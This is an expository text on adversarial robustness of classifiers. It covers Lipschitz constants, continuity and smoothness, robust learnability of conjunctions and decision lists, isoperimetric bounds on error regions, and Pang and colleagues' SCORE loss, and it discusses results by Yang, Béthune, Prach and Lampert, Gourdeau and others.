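- The score has a small Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\|x-x'\|$ holds for every pair of inputs.
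- The score is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps, although it may be as steep as one likes.
- The class probabilities vary slowly. With two classes, a network usually computes the probability from the score as $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$.

In the earlier problem with a threshold at 0.5, a score can have one of these properties without another. Each score below is negative to the left of the threshold and positive to the right.

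| Score | Continuous? | Lipschitz constant | Probability of label 1 at 0.48 and at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x-0.5$ | Yes | 1 | 49.5% and 50.5% |
| $1000(x-0.5)$ | Yes | 1,000 | Almost 0% and almost 100% |
| −1 below 0.5, +1 above | No | None | 27% and 73% |

All three scores give the same predictions. The class is constant within 0.1 of the input 0.4. It changes between 0.48 and 0.52 even when the score is continuous, because the score can pass through zero. A locally constant class also does not require a finite Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) shows this with two training points of different classes and a classifier that switches abruptly halfway between them. The prediction is constant around each point out to half the distance between them, but the slope at the switch is infinite.

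The Lipschitz constant alone does not restrict a classifier's decisions. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that an ordinary network always has some finite constant $L$, and that dividing its scores by $L$ lowers the constant to 1 without changing any prediction. They also showed that a network with a constant of at most 1 can memorise random labels, by training one to 99.96% accuracy on a randomly labelled version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

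Ordinary training tends to increase the Lipschitz constant without improving accuracy. Béthune and colleagues give an example with two inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are also −1 and 1. The score $f(x) = Wx$ classifies both correctly for any positive $W$, but the usual loss, $\log(1+e^{-W})$, keeps falling as $W$ grows, from 0.31 at $W=1$ to 0.007 at $W=5$. The loss has no minimum, so training can keep making the score steeper and the probabilities more extreme while the threshold stays at zero.

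### How steep a score has to be

A score has to be steep if it gives confident and opposite answers to two nearby inputs. Suppose that $f(x) = m$ and $f(x') = -m$, and that the inputs are a distance $d$ apart. The Lipschitz condition for this pair gives

$$2m = |f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \ge \frac{2m}{d}.$$

The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm. A score that is +1 on one and −1 on the other must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least $2/0.212$, or about 9.4. For SVHN, where the smallest such distance is 0.094, the constant must be at least 21.

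Confident probabilities require much steeper scores. Giving one CIFAR-10 image of the pair a probability of 99% and the other 1% requires scores of about +4.6 and −4.6, and therefore a constant of at least 43. A score with a constant of 1 can still classify both images correctly, but if its values for the two images are symmetric around zero, they cannot go beyond ±0.106, which corresponds to probabilities of about 53% and 47%.

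The Lipschitz constant $L$ also guarantees that the class is constant within a distance of $m/L$ from $x$, where $m$ is the score at $x$, because the score cannot reach zero within that distance. Multiplying the score by ten leaves the guarantee unchanged, since it multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten. The lower bound on $L$ limits $m/L$ to at most $d/2$. For the CIFAR-10 pair, this limit is 0.106, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

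### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can reach this limit whenever the classes are separated. Let $\mathcal{X}^+$ and $\mathcal{X}^-$ be the sets of all inputs that the data can contain from each class, and suppose that they are at least $2r$ apart. The score is

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^+)}{2r},$$

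where each distance runs to the nearest member of the set. On an input from the positive class, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. Moving an input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$. The score therefore keeps its sign at every distance below $r$ from the data.

With more than two classes, the construction computes $\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)})/r$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the smallest value. For example, if a cat photograph is 0.212 from the nearest truck and $r = 0.106$, its values are 0 for cat and 2 for truck. A perturbation of 0.031 can raise the cat value to at most 0.29 and lower the truck value to no less than 1.71, so the prediction remains cat.

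The theorem is a good counterargument to the claim that a smooth classifier must be inaccurate, but only when accuracy is measured with labels copied from the data. The constructed classifier assigns each perturbed image to the class whose real images are closest in pixel values. The MNIST classes are far enough apart that this classifier would keep the original label throughout a ball of radius 0.3 around each image, so it would misclassify every altered digit in that ball that people read as a different digit.

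The construction also requires the complete set of possible images of each class. With only training images, the natural substitute is to copy the label of the nearest one. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that this rule works given enough data. If some classifier is robust to changes of size $\delta$ in each of $D$ input values, about $37\,(1/\delta)^D$ training examples are enough for an average robust accuracy of 99% at a radius of $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and $\delta = 0.1$, this is $37 \times 10^{3072}$ images. Real images may need far fewer examples, since the formula covers the worst case, but the existence of a smooth classifier gives little assurance that anyone can learn it.

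### What happens when training enforces smoothness

Yang and colleagues compared training methods that make networks smoother to different degrees. For each test image, they searched the ball for the point with the largest ratio of change in the class outputs to change in the image. They averaged these ratios to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. Their CIFAR-10 results, at a radius of 0.031, include gradient regularisation, which penalises steep slopes directly, and TRADES, which adds a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for changes in the output within the ball.

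| Training method | Estimated constant | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack | Drop from training to test | Same drop under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 14.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 16.3 points | 49.9 points |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 14.5 points | 42.7 points |
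| TRADES, $\beta = 6$, with dropout | 8.1 | 84.7% | 52.3% | 11.9 points | 26.5 points |

The more robust networks are generally smoother, but the Lipschitz constant does not determine how robust a network is. Gradient regularisation and adversarial training give nearly the same constant, yet the adversarially trained network is right twice as often under attack. One likely reason is that robustness depends on the margin as well as the slope. The estimated constant also depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so a lower value may partly reflect smaller outputs.

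The networks trained to be smooth lose much more accuracy between training and test images than the ordinary network does. Yang and colleagues find that imposing smoothness on neural networks, at least by these methods, "appears to hurt generalization instead of helping". For linear classifiers on well-separated data, by contrast, limiting the slope increases the margin and helps generalisation.

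Results with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cast doubt on whether smoothness itself improves generalisation. Adding dropout to TRADES made the network smoother and improved its generalisation. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout narrowed the generalisation gaps but made the network less smooth, raising its estimated Lipschitz constant from 26.2 to 31.6.

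Too strong a penalty can still reduce accuracy, and the limit depends on the network's capacity. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered a small network's estimated constant from 9.7 to 2.9, but it also lowered test accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack from 96.6% to 93.7%. The same change made a larger network smoother without losing accuracy, and its accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 98.7%.

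Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that a shortage of data limits smooth classifiers on CIFAR-10. They built networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1 in Euclidean distance. One network classified almost all training images correctly and was provably robust on them within a distance of 1, about seven times their usual radius, but it did much worse on test images. A single architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss function. Doubling the number of training images raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%.

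Data near the boundary may be especially scarce. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains this with two sets of points in a plane. Any line that separates the sets is perfectly accurate, but only one line is as far as possible from both, and finding it requires examples from the edges of the two sets. A classifier trained only on typical images of cats and trucks may separate them correctly without learning how far each class extends.

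### When a small detail decides the class

A single Lipschitz bound applies equally to all changes of the same size, whether or not they turn the picture into a different digit. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, a 4 and a 9 were 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while noise that left a 4 readable had a size of 4.8. A score that is +1 on the 4 and −1 on the 9 needs a Lipschitz constant of at least $2/2.83$, or 0.71. Guaranteeing that a 4 with a score of 1 keeps its label under the noise requires a constant of at most $1/4.8$, or 0.21, so no score can meet both requirements.

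A classifier could nevertheless handle both changes correctly. A linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$ when the input changes by $\delta$. For a given size of $\delta$, the score changes most when $\delta$ points along $w$ and not at all when $\delta$ is at right angles to $w$. If $w$ points along the stroke that turns the 4 into a 9, noise in other directions has little effect on the score. The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity only in the steepest direction, so no bound on it can let the score respond properly to the stroke while ruling out the same sensitivity to noise.

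A smooth score can accommodate a boundary that is closer to some images than to others more easily than one that is closer in some directions than in others. Suppose one image is 0.05 from the true boundary and another is 2 away. A score with a margin of 1 on both must fall from 1 to 0 within 0.05 of the first image, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 20. Béthune and colleagues favour a score equal to the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its constant is 1 everywhere, and the two images get margins of 0.05 and 2. Among the most accurate classifiers, this score gives the largest guarantees, and the boundary can have any shape. They trained a network to approximate it for a jagged, snowflake-like boundary. However, the 4 still gets a margin of less than 2.83 because its nearest boundary lies in the direction of the 9, so the guarantee does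 not cover the harmless noise.

CIFAR-10 also contains useful information in directions along which the images vary little. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. A network using only the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance, reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A network using only the first 16 components, which contain 72% of the variance, reached only 43%.

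A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant and a large margin cannot use the weak directions, because an attacker can overwrite the information in them with a small change to the image. Whether a classifier should use them depends on whether they contain details that help people recognise the object or patterns that happen to accompany certain classes in this dataset. High test accuracy does not show which they contain.

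Prach and Lampert's theoretical example has the same ambiguity. For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 22 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. An arbitrary rule also determines the label from the large features. A classifier can get perfect accuracy by reading the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature. A robust classifier must therefore learn the rule, which assigns a label to each of about 4.2 million combinations of the large features. The training set contains at most 1.2% of these combinations, and on average no learning algorithm reaches a robust accuracy of 51%.

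The data do not determine the label once an attacker flips the tiny feature, as with the two equal bits in the example by Gourdeau and colleagues. Prach and Lampert keep the old label, which would be right if the tiny feature came from a flaw in the camera but wrong if it were the faint stroke that distinguishes two letters.

### When the images themselves vary smoothly

Smoothness in the data can make the true label less stable. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns $k$ standard normal random numbers into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no class contains more than half of the images, their theorem implies that at least 83% of images lie within $2L$ of another generated image with a different predicted class. They rescale the images so that their average size is at least $\sqrt{k-1}$. With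 $L = 1$ and $k = 10{,}000$, a change of about 2% of the average image size is enough to change the predicted class of these images.

The theorem holds for every classifier, including one that always gives the true label. Under these conditions, at least 83% of the balls of radius $2L$ therefore contain an image whose true label differs from that of the image at the center. Because the theorem uses the prediction-change definition, some of the changes it counts as vulnerability may be correct. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, a smooth generator with very many random inputs cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

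Their estimate for CIFAR-10, based on a generator with 100 random inputs, is much less severe. It implies that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most a tenth of the image's Euclidean norm alters the predicted class. If pixel values are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a distance of about 2.8, while a perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.7. The estimate therefore does not rule out a classifier that is both correct and robust at the usual radius of 8/255.

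### Is continuity the obstacle?

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati make a more radical objection in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023, revised 2025). They argue that networks trade accuracy for robustness because their scores are continuous, and that a good classifier may have to combine separate models for different regions of the input space.

Their theorem concerns inputs made of complex numbers and uses holomorphic functions, which are complex functions with a derivative everywhere. Suppose that in each of several overlapping regions, the decision boundary is the set where some holomorphic function equals zero. The theorem states that, on a suitable domain, a continuous score with this boundary exists if and only if a single holomorphic function on the whole domain is zero exactly on the boundary. If the domain has holes, the functions for the individual regions may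 not combine into one. Barati and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that robust boundaries in general lack a continuous score.

For two classes of real images, a continuous score always exists. One such score is $t(x)$ times the distance from $x$ to the boundary, where $t(x)$ is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. This score shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches the boundary from either side, so it does not jump, and its sign is correct everywhere else. Holes in the domain make no difference. The boundaries in the theorem are also unlike boundaries between classes. For example, the function $f(z) = z$ is zero at a single point of the complex plane, which does not divide the plane into two sides.

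Barati and colleagues also object that Yang and colleagues assume classifiers that work locally can be merged into one continuous classifier. The distance construction does not need merging, because its formula applies to the whole input space.

#### Separate models for clean and attacked images

To look for the effect in practice, Barati and colleagues trained a holomorphic classifier on clean images and attacked it at a radius of 0.3. The classifier had an extra output that served as a detector, and they kept the attacked images it flagged. They then trained one model on clean images, one on the flagged images, and one on both.

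| Training images | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 89.0% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacked only | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

A system that always used the right specialist would beat the joint model by 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points on MNIST, and by 2.7 and 1.1 points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. In a second version with ordinary networks, Barati and colleagues repeated the comparison 20 times on each of four similar datasets. The joint network did statistically significantly worse on all four, with test statistics between 5.2 and 10.8 against a critical value of 2.54. As a control, they had networks imitate the output of a random continuous network. The disadvantage was not significant there, although one test statistic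 came close at 2.43.

Continuity cannot explain the disadvantage if the two sets are separated, as the experiment intends. Let $h_B$ be the score of the model for the clean set $B$, and $h_H$ that of the model for the attacked set $H$. The following score combines them:

$$F(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,H)\,h_B(x) + \mathrm{dist}(x,B)\,h_H(x)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,H)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}.$$

On the clean set, $\mathrm{dist}(x,B)$ is zero and $F$ equals $h_B$. On the attacked set, $F$ equals $h_H$. Between the two sets $F$ changes continuously, so a single continuous score matches both specialists. If the sets are close together, $F$ may have to be very steep, but then the difficulty is the Lipschitz constant or finding the function by training.

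The result has simpler explanations, such as limited capacity or incomplete training. The joint model has to learn two tasks, while each specialist learns one. The holomorphic models also reached only 89% accuracy on clean MNIST images, compared with 99% for ordinary networks. The control does not rule out these explanations, because copying a random network is a different task from classifying images. Yang and colleagues' larger MNIST network, which is continuous, reached 99.6% accuracy on clean images and 98.7% under attack, although at the smaller radius of 0.1.

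The experiment also does not establish that switching between models is robust. The detector found only 41% of the attacked MNIST images and 46% of those from Fashion-MNIST, and Barati and colleagues say that an attacker with access to both models could evade both. On CIFAR-10, their classifier reached only 25% accuracy and they could not generate any adversarial examples, so they make no claim about colour photographs. They conclude that the question of continuity remains open, but the distance construction already answers it for separated classes.

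### Which smoothness, and over what distance

A classifier should keep its prediction constant only as far as the true label stays constant. In photographs, pixel changes of one or two steps out of 255 are unlikely to change the true label. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that a constant prediction is right for most images but wrong for some. At 0.3 on MNIST, it is wrong for at least 14% of the digits tested. Because the prediction should change when the true label does, Pang and co-authors argue that the usual training formula overcorrects towards smoothness.

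A small Lipschitz constant $L$ is useful for guaranteeing that a prediction stays the same near an image, but it should be judged relative to the margin $m$, because the guarantee covers a distance of $m/L$. That distance should not extend past the nearest true boundary, which is closer for some images than for others. Béthune and colleagues prove that the score with the largest average guarantee can be wrong on almost half of all inputs, even if the classes do not overlap, so maximizing that average is a poor aim. A uniform bound also applies equally to a stroke and to noise of the same size, which is a reason to allow larger perturbations in harmless directions than in ones that change the label.

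Continuity does not limit how quickly a prediction can change. A continuous classifier can be accurate and robust on separated classes, but continuity does not guarantee either.

Slowly varying probabilities can hide real distinctions. Béthune and colleagues trained a network on two classes, each with 90% of its examples in a large cluster and the rest in a small one. When the loss encouraged gradual changes, the network treated the small clusters as noise. It fitted the data better when the researchers allowed sharper changes. The probability of a class should change as fast as the evidence for it does. It should be near the middle for a photograph that people disagree about and change quickly when a single stroke turns a 4 into a 9.

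## Learning and training against the true label at each point

The error-region definition compares each prediction with the true label of the same input, so it is the natural test if a classifier's probabilities should follow the evidence at each input. A learner has to do more under this definition than under one that copies the label at the centre of each ball to the rest of the ball, because the training data give the true label only at the centre and the learner has to work out the others.

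In the standard framework of learning theory, a learner receives random inputs with their true labels, which come from some function in a known class, such as the conjunctions. The learner must, with high probability, output a classifier that is nearly always right. The class is efficiently learnable if the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of input bits $n$. Gourdeau and colleagues kept this framework but required low error-region risk instead of low ordinary error, and studied how many examples the learner then needs.

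### When examples cannot settle the label

A dictator function returns one input bit regardless of the others. In the earlier example, the first two bits are always equal in the data, so a learner cannot tell whether the target returns the first bit ($c_1$) or the second ($c_2$). Gourdeau and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that the class cannot be learned robustly.

Let $R(h,c)$ be the error-region risk of a classifier $h$ at one flip when $c$ is the true function. If an attacker flips the first bit of any input from the data, $c_1$ and $c_2$ give different answers for the resulting string, so $h$ must disagree with at least one of them. Every input therefore adds to at least one of the two risks:

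$$R(h,c_1) + R(h,c_2) \;\ge\; R(c_1,c_2) = 1.$$

At least one of the risks is 1/2 or more. Extra examples don't help, because $c_1$ and $c_2$ label all of them identically. Yet a learner that outputs either function has zero ordinary error.

Assigning the original label to perturbed inputs can make a problem of this kind easy. Suppose the first three bits are always equal and the true label is the value of one of them. A classifier that takes the majority of the three bits keeps the original label after any single flip, so its corrupted-instance risk is zero. Its error-region risk is 1, because an attacker can flip the bit that determines the true label, which changes the true label but not the majority. The corrupted-instance definition makes the problem solvable by stipulating that the flipped input keeps its original label, which the data do not show.

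The difficulty extends beyond dictators. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the data may follow any distribution, a learner can robustly learn only trivial classes from a polynomial number of examples. A trivial class contains either one function, or two that give opposite answers on every input, so the learner needs at most one example to identify the right function.

To prove this, Gourdeau and colleagues take two functions from a non-trivial class that agree on some string and disagree on another. If the first string is changed into the second one bit at a time, some step must go from a string $z$ where the functions agree to a neighbour where they disagree. They then choose a distribution in which each bit that matters to either function almost always has the same value as in $z$. If 20 bits matter and each differs from its value in $z$ with probability one in a billion, a sample of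 a million examples has at most a 2% chance of containing any such difference. Without a difference, the two functions agree on the whole sample, so a learner cannot tell which is the true one. But on nearly every input, an attacker can make them disagree by flipping one bit.

Every string has some probability under this distribution, so a large enough sample would identify the target. The theorem rules out only learning from samples of polynomial size. It is also a worst-case result, since the distribution is chosen to defeat the learner. But real data contain similar regularities. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and an attacker can break that pattern.

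### How many flips a learner can withstand

Gourdeau and colleagues rule out the worst cases by assuming that the probabilities of any two strings that differ in one bit are within a fixed factor of each other. This excludes distributions in which some bits always agree, and includes the uniform distribution, where the factor is 1. Under this assumption, a learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions from a polynomial number of examples if the attacker may flip about $\log n$ bits. If the number of flips grows faster than $\log n$, no learner can do so, even under the uniform distribution.

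The positive result uses FIND-S, the algorithm that starts with all variables and deletes those that a positive example, a string with label 1, rules out. Suppose that inputs are uniform strings of 1,000 bits and the attacker may flip ten, which is roughly $\log_2 1000$. How the learner succeeds depends on the length of the true rule:

- One string in 32 satisfies a five-bit rule. About 640 examples contain 20 positive ones, which is enough to delete all 995 irrelevant variables with a probability of about 99.9%. The learner then has the exact rule, and its error-region risk is zero at every radius.
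- One string in about a million satisfies a 20-bit rule, but the attacker can reach such a string from more than half of all inputs. The learner therefore has to find the rule, for which it needs about 20 million examples. This is still only about $20n^2$.
- Hardly any string satisfies a 40-bit rule, so the learner sees no positive examples and answers 0 almost everywhere. This is safe because a typical string has 20 zeros among the listed bits. The attacker can turn all of them into ones for only about 0.1% of inputs.

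If the attacker can flip 20 bits, the 40-bit rule is no longer safe. Suppose the true rule is one of two such rules with no variables in common. A sample of a million strings almost certainly contains none that satisfies either rule, so every label is 0 and the learner cannot tell which rule is true. For about half of all inputs, the attacker can satisfy one rule without satisfying the other. By the same argument as for dictators, any classifier the learner outputs has a risk of at least about 25% for one of the two rules. Its ordinary error can still be less than one in a trillion, because a classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only on strings that satisfy the true rule.

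*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proved that the number of examples needed to learn monotone conjunctions grows at least exponentially with the number of flips allowed. This explains the logarithm in the earlier result, since an exponential function of $\log n$ is polynomial in $n$.

They also extended the positive result to decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. If each condition tests at most a fixed number of bits, a learner can withstand about $\log n$ flips with a polynomial number of examples. The proof shows that if two such lists differ on a small enough set of strings, the set of strings within $\log n$ flips of a disagreement is also small. An ordinary learning algorithm is therefore robust if it runs to a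 higher accuracy than the task otherwise requires. It is an open question whether this holds for every efficiently learnable class under the uniform distribution, but the classes studied so far suggest it does.

Some of the difficulty of robust learning does not depend on how the label is defined. In 2019 Gourdeau and colleagues took a function that is hard to learn, repeated each of its input bits $2k+1$ times and added the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the extra bit. An attacker with $k$ flips can falsify that bit but cannot change the majority in any group of copies, so a robust learner has to learn the hard function. The true label depends only on those majorities, so it stays constant in every ball around the data, and the problem is equally hard under the corrupted-instance definition.

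### Asking for labels nearby

A learner that can choose which inputs to have labelled may need far fewer examples. If it can query the label of any string, it can identify a monotone conjunction in $n$ queries. It starts from the string of all ones, which always has label 1, and sets one bit at a time to 0. If the label changes, that bit is in the rule. After testing every bit, the learner has the exact rule, so no number of flips can make it wrong.

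Such queries can be useless for images. Baum and Lang found in 1992 that when an algorithm chose which handwritten characters to have labelled, people often could not recognise them. Awasthi and co-authors therefore proposed local membership queries, which ask only for the labels of points close to training examples. For example, a local query could ask a person to label a slightly altered photograph.

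Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, prove that local membership queries do not raise the logarithmic limit for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. The total number of examples and queries still grows exponentially with the number of flips. The 40-bit rule illustrates why. A random string of 1,000 bits has about 500 zeros. If the learner changes 20 of them to ones and asks for the new label, each of the rule's 40 bits has about a 52% chance of being 1, compared with 50% before. The new string then satisfies the rule with probability of about $0.52^{40}$, or one in 230 billion, which is only about five times the probability for a random string. Nearly every answer is therefore 0 and gives the learner almost no information.

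A more powerful query, the local equivalence query, covers a whole ball at once. The learner submits its current classifier and a training example, and the reply either confirms that the classifier is right throughout the ball around the example or gives a point where it is wrong. In the two-dictator problem, a single query is enough. The learner submits $c_1$, and if the target is $c_2$, the reply is a string whose first two bits differ.

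If the query covers a ball as large as the attacker's, Gourdeau and colleagues give algorithms that learn robustly under every distribution. For a finite class, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in it. If the query covers a smaller ball, then for many classes no algorithm can learn robustly under every distribution, however many examples it has. For example, suppose that the first three bits of every input in the data are 0, and that the target is one of two functions. One outputs 1 when the first and second bits are both 1, and the other outputs 1 when the first and third bits are both 1. Both functions output 0 everywhere within one flip of the data, so queries of radius 1 cannot distinguish them. An attacker who can flip two bits can turn 000 into 110, where the functions disagree.

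Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an adversary able to generate real errors could replace these queries, which would make the method a form of adversarial training. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it would need the true label of every candidate. A person could label a single image but could not confirm that a classifier is right on every image in a ball.

### A small error region lies close to most inputs

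Even if a learner overcomes these obstacles and is wrong on only 1% of uniformly random $n$-bit strings, an attacker can turn half of all strings into real errors by flipping bits. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $n$, fewer than about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips are enough, whatever the classifier and the true function are. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips, or 1.2% of the bits.

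The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. The most familiar one is that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. On bit strings, the corresponding shape is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within a certain number of flips of some centre. Of all sets of a given size, a Hamming ball has the fewest strings just outside it, so the set of strings from which an attacker can reach it grows most slowly as more flips are allowed. An error region of this shape is therefore the best case for the classifier.

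It is easy to calculate how fast a Hamming ball grows. With the string of all zeros as the centre, the ball contains all strings that have at most a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random string is approximately normal, with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about $1.16\sqrt{n}$ ones. After that many flips, the attacker can reach the error region from every string with at most $n/2$ ones, which is half of all strings. Twice as many flips are enough for 99% of strings. In general, raising the error from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ takes about

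$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right)$$

flips, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For every $n$, and not just in the limit, Diochnos and colleagues prove that $1.52\sqrt{n}$ flips are enough to raise the error from 1% to 50%.

According to the formula, lowering the initial error from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the number of flips the attacker needs for half of all inputs, to about $2.4\sqrt{n}$. The attacker needs far fewer flips if the error region is scattered. For example, a random 1% of all 1,000-bit strings would contain a neighbour of almost every string, so one flip would usually be enough.

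The errors in this result are real because the prediction differs from the true label of the altered string. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial examples are not only a side effect of copying the original string's label to the altered one. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but one that is right 99% of the time may still have them.

Diochnos and colleagues caution that their theorem, like the other limits proven at the time, does not cover distributions that generate images or sounds. Gourdeau and colleagues report that Mahloujifar and co-authors later extended the theorem to a wider family of distributions. The theorem proves only that the errors exist, and Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could find them efficiently.

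### Matching the label probabilities at each point

To train a network on true labels, one needs a loss that refers to them. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose one that they call the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It uses the probability of each label instead of a single correct one. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$, and let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the network's estimate. In these terms, the standard training formula and SCORE are

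$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\mathrm{standard}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B_r(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)\Big],\\
R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B_r(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. The two formulas differ in one symbol. The standard one compares the network's output at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x$, while SCORE compares it with the true probabilities at $x'$.

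Suppose an image has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a perturbation that blurs the ears lowers the probability to 60%. The standard formula is lowest when the network still gives 90% for the perturbed image. Pang and colleagues call this preference local invariance. SCORE is lowest when the network gives 60%. They call this preference local equivariance, because the output should change with the true probability. A network that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero. Its standard risk is above zero whenever the true probabilities vary within the balls, so the standard formula does not count it as perfectly robust.

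For a small radius $r$, SCORE can be written as a condition on slopes. Pang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, and assume that the network underestimates the most probable label and overestimates the others. SCORE is then approximately the ordinary error plus

$$2r\;\mathbb{E}_x\big\|\nabla_x p(y^* \mid x) - \nabla_x p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big\|,$$

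where $y^*$ is the most probable label at $x$. The norm of the slopes is the dual of the one that defines the ball. The same calculation for the standard formula gives a penalty on the network's own slope, $2r\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla_x p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\|$. The standard formula thus favours a flat output, while SCORE favours one that is as steep as the truth.

### A bound from the triangle inequality

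Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so it is impossible to compute SCORE for them directly. Pang and colleagues prove that SCORE is nevertheless tied to the standard risk if a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence, which is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. For an input $x$ and a point $x'$ in its ball, consider three distributions: the truth at $x$, the truth at $x'$ and the network's output at $x'$. They form a triangle with sides

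$$
\begin{aligned}
m &= D\big(p(y \mid x),\, p_\theta(y \mid x')\big) && \text{(standard error)}\\
s &= D\big(p(y \mid x'),\, p_\theta(y \mid x')\big) && \text{(SCORE error)}\\
v &= D\big(p(y \mid x),\, p(y \mid x')\big) && \text{(variation in the truth)}
\end{aligned}
$$

No side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, so $s \le m + v$, $m \le s + v$ and $v \le m + s$. Each inequality still holds after taking the largest value of every term over the ball, because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Averaging over all inputs turns the three sides into the standard risk $M$, the SCORE risk $S$ and a constant $C$. The inequalities become $S \le M + C$, $M \le S + C$ and $C \le M + S$, or in one line

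$$|M - C| \;\le\; S \;\le\; M + C.$$

The constant $C$ is the largest change in the true label distribution within the ball around an input, averaged over all inputs. It depends on the data and the radius but not on the network. If the true probabilities are constant in every ball, $C$ is zero and the two risks are equal. Pang and colleagues expect $C$ to be larger for more complex datasets, but they cannot calculate it for real ones.

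In the cat example, $C$ is 0.3 if the distance is the difference in the probability of "cat" and this is the only perturbation. A network that gives the perturbed image a 90% probability of "cat" has a standard risk of 0 and a SCORE of 0.3, while one that gives it 60% has a standard risk of 0.3 and a SCORE of 0. Training that reduces the standard risk to 0 therefore leaves SCORE at $C$.

If every probability is 0 or 1 and $D$ is 1 whenever two labels differ, $M$ is the corrupted-instance risk, $S$ is the error-region risk, and $C$ is the share of balls in which the true label changes. As observed earlier, the two risks differ by at most $C$. The theorem adds that the error-region risk is at least $C - M$, so a classifier whose corrupted-instance risk is below $C$ must be wrong somewhere in the balls, as the certified MNIST model was. In the uneven threshold problem, $C$ is 0.20 and the threshold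 at 0.6 has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.08, so its error-region risk must be at least 0.12, and it is in fact 0.24.

### A demonstration on a line

Pang and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with two labels and known true probabilities, where each input is a single number and the ball around it extends 1 in both directions. They trained a small network with each formula on 60,000 examples. With SCORE, the output came close to the true probability curve, and they attribute the remaining gap to the network's limited capacity. With the standard formula, the output converged to a different, smoother curve.

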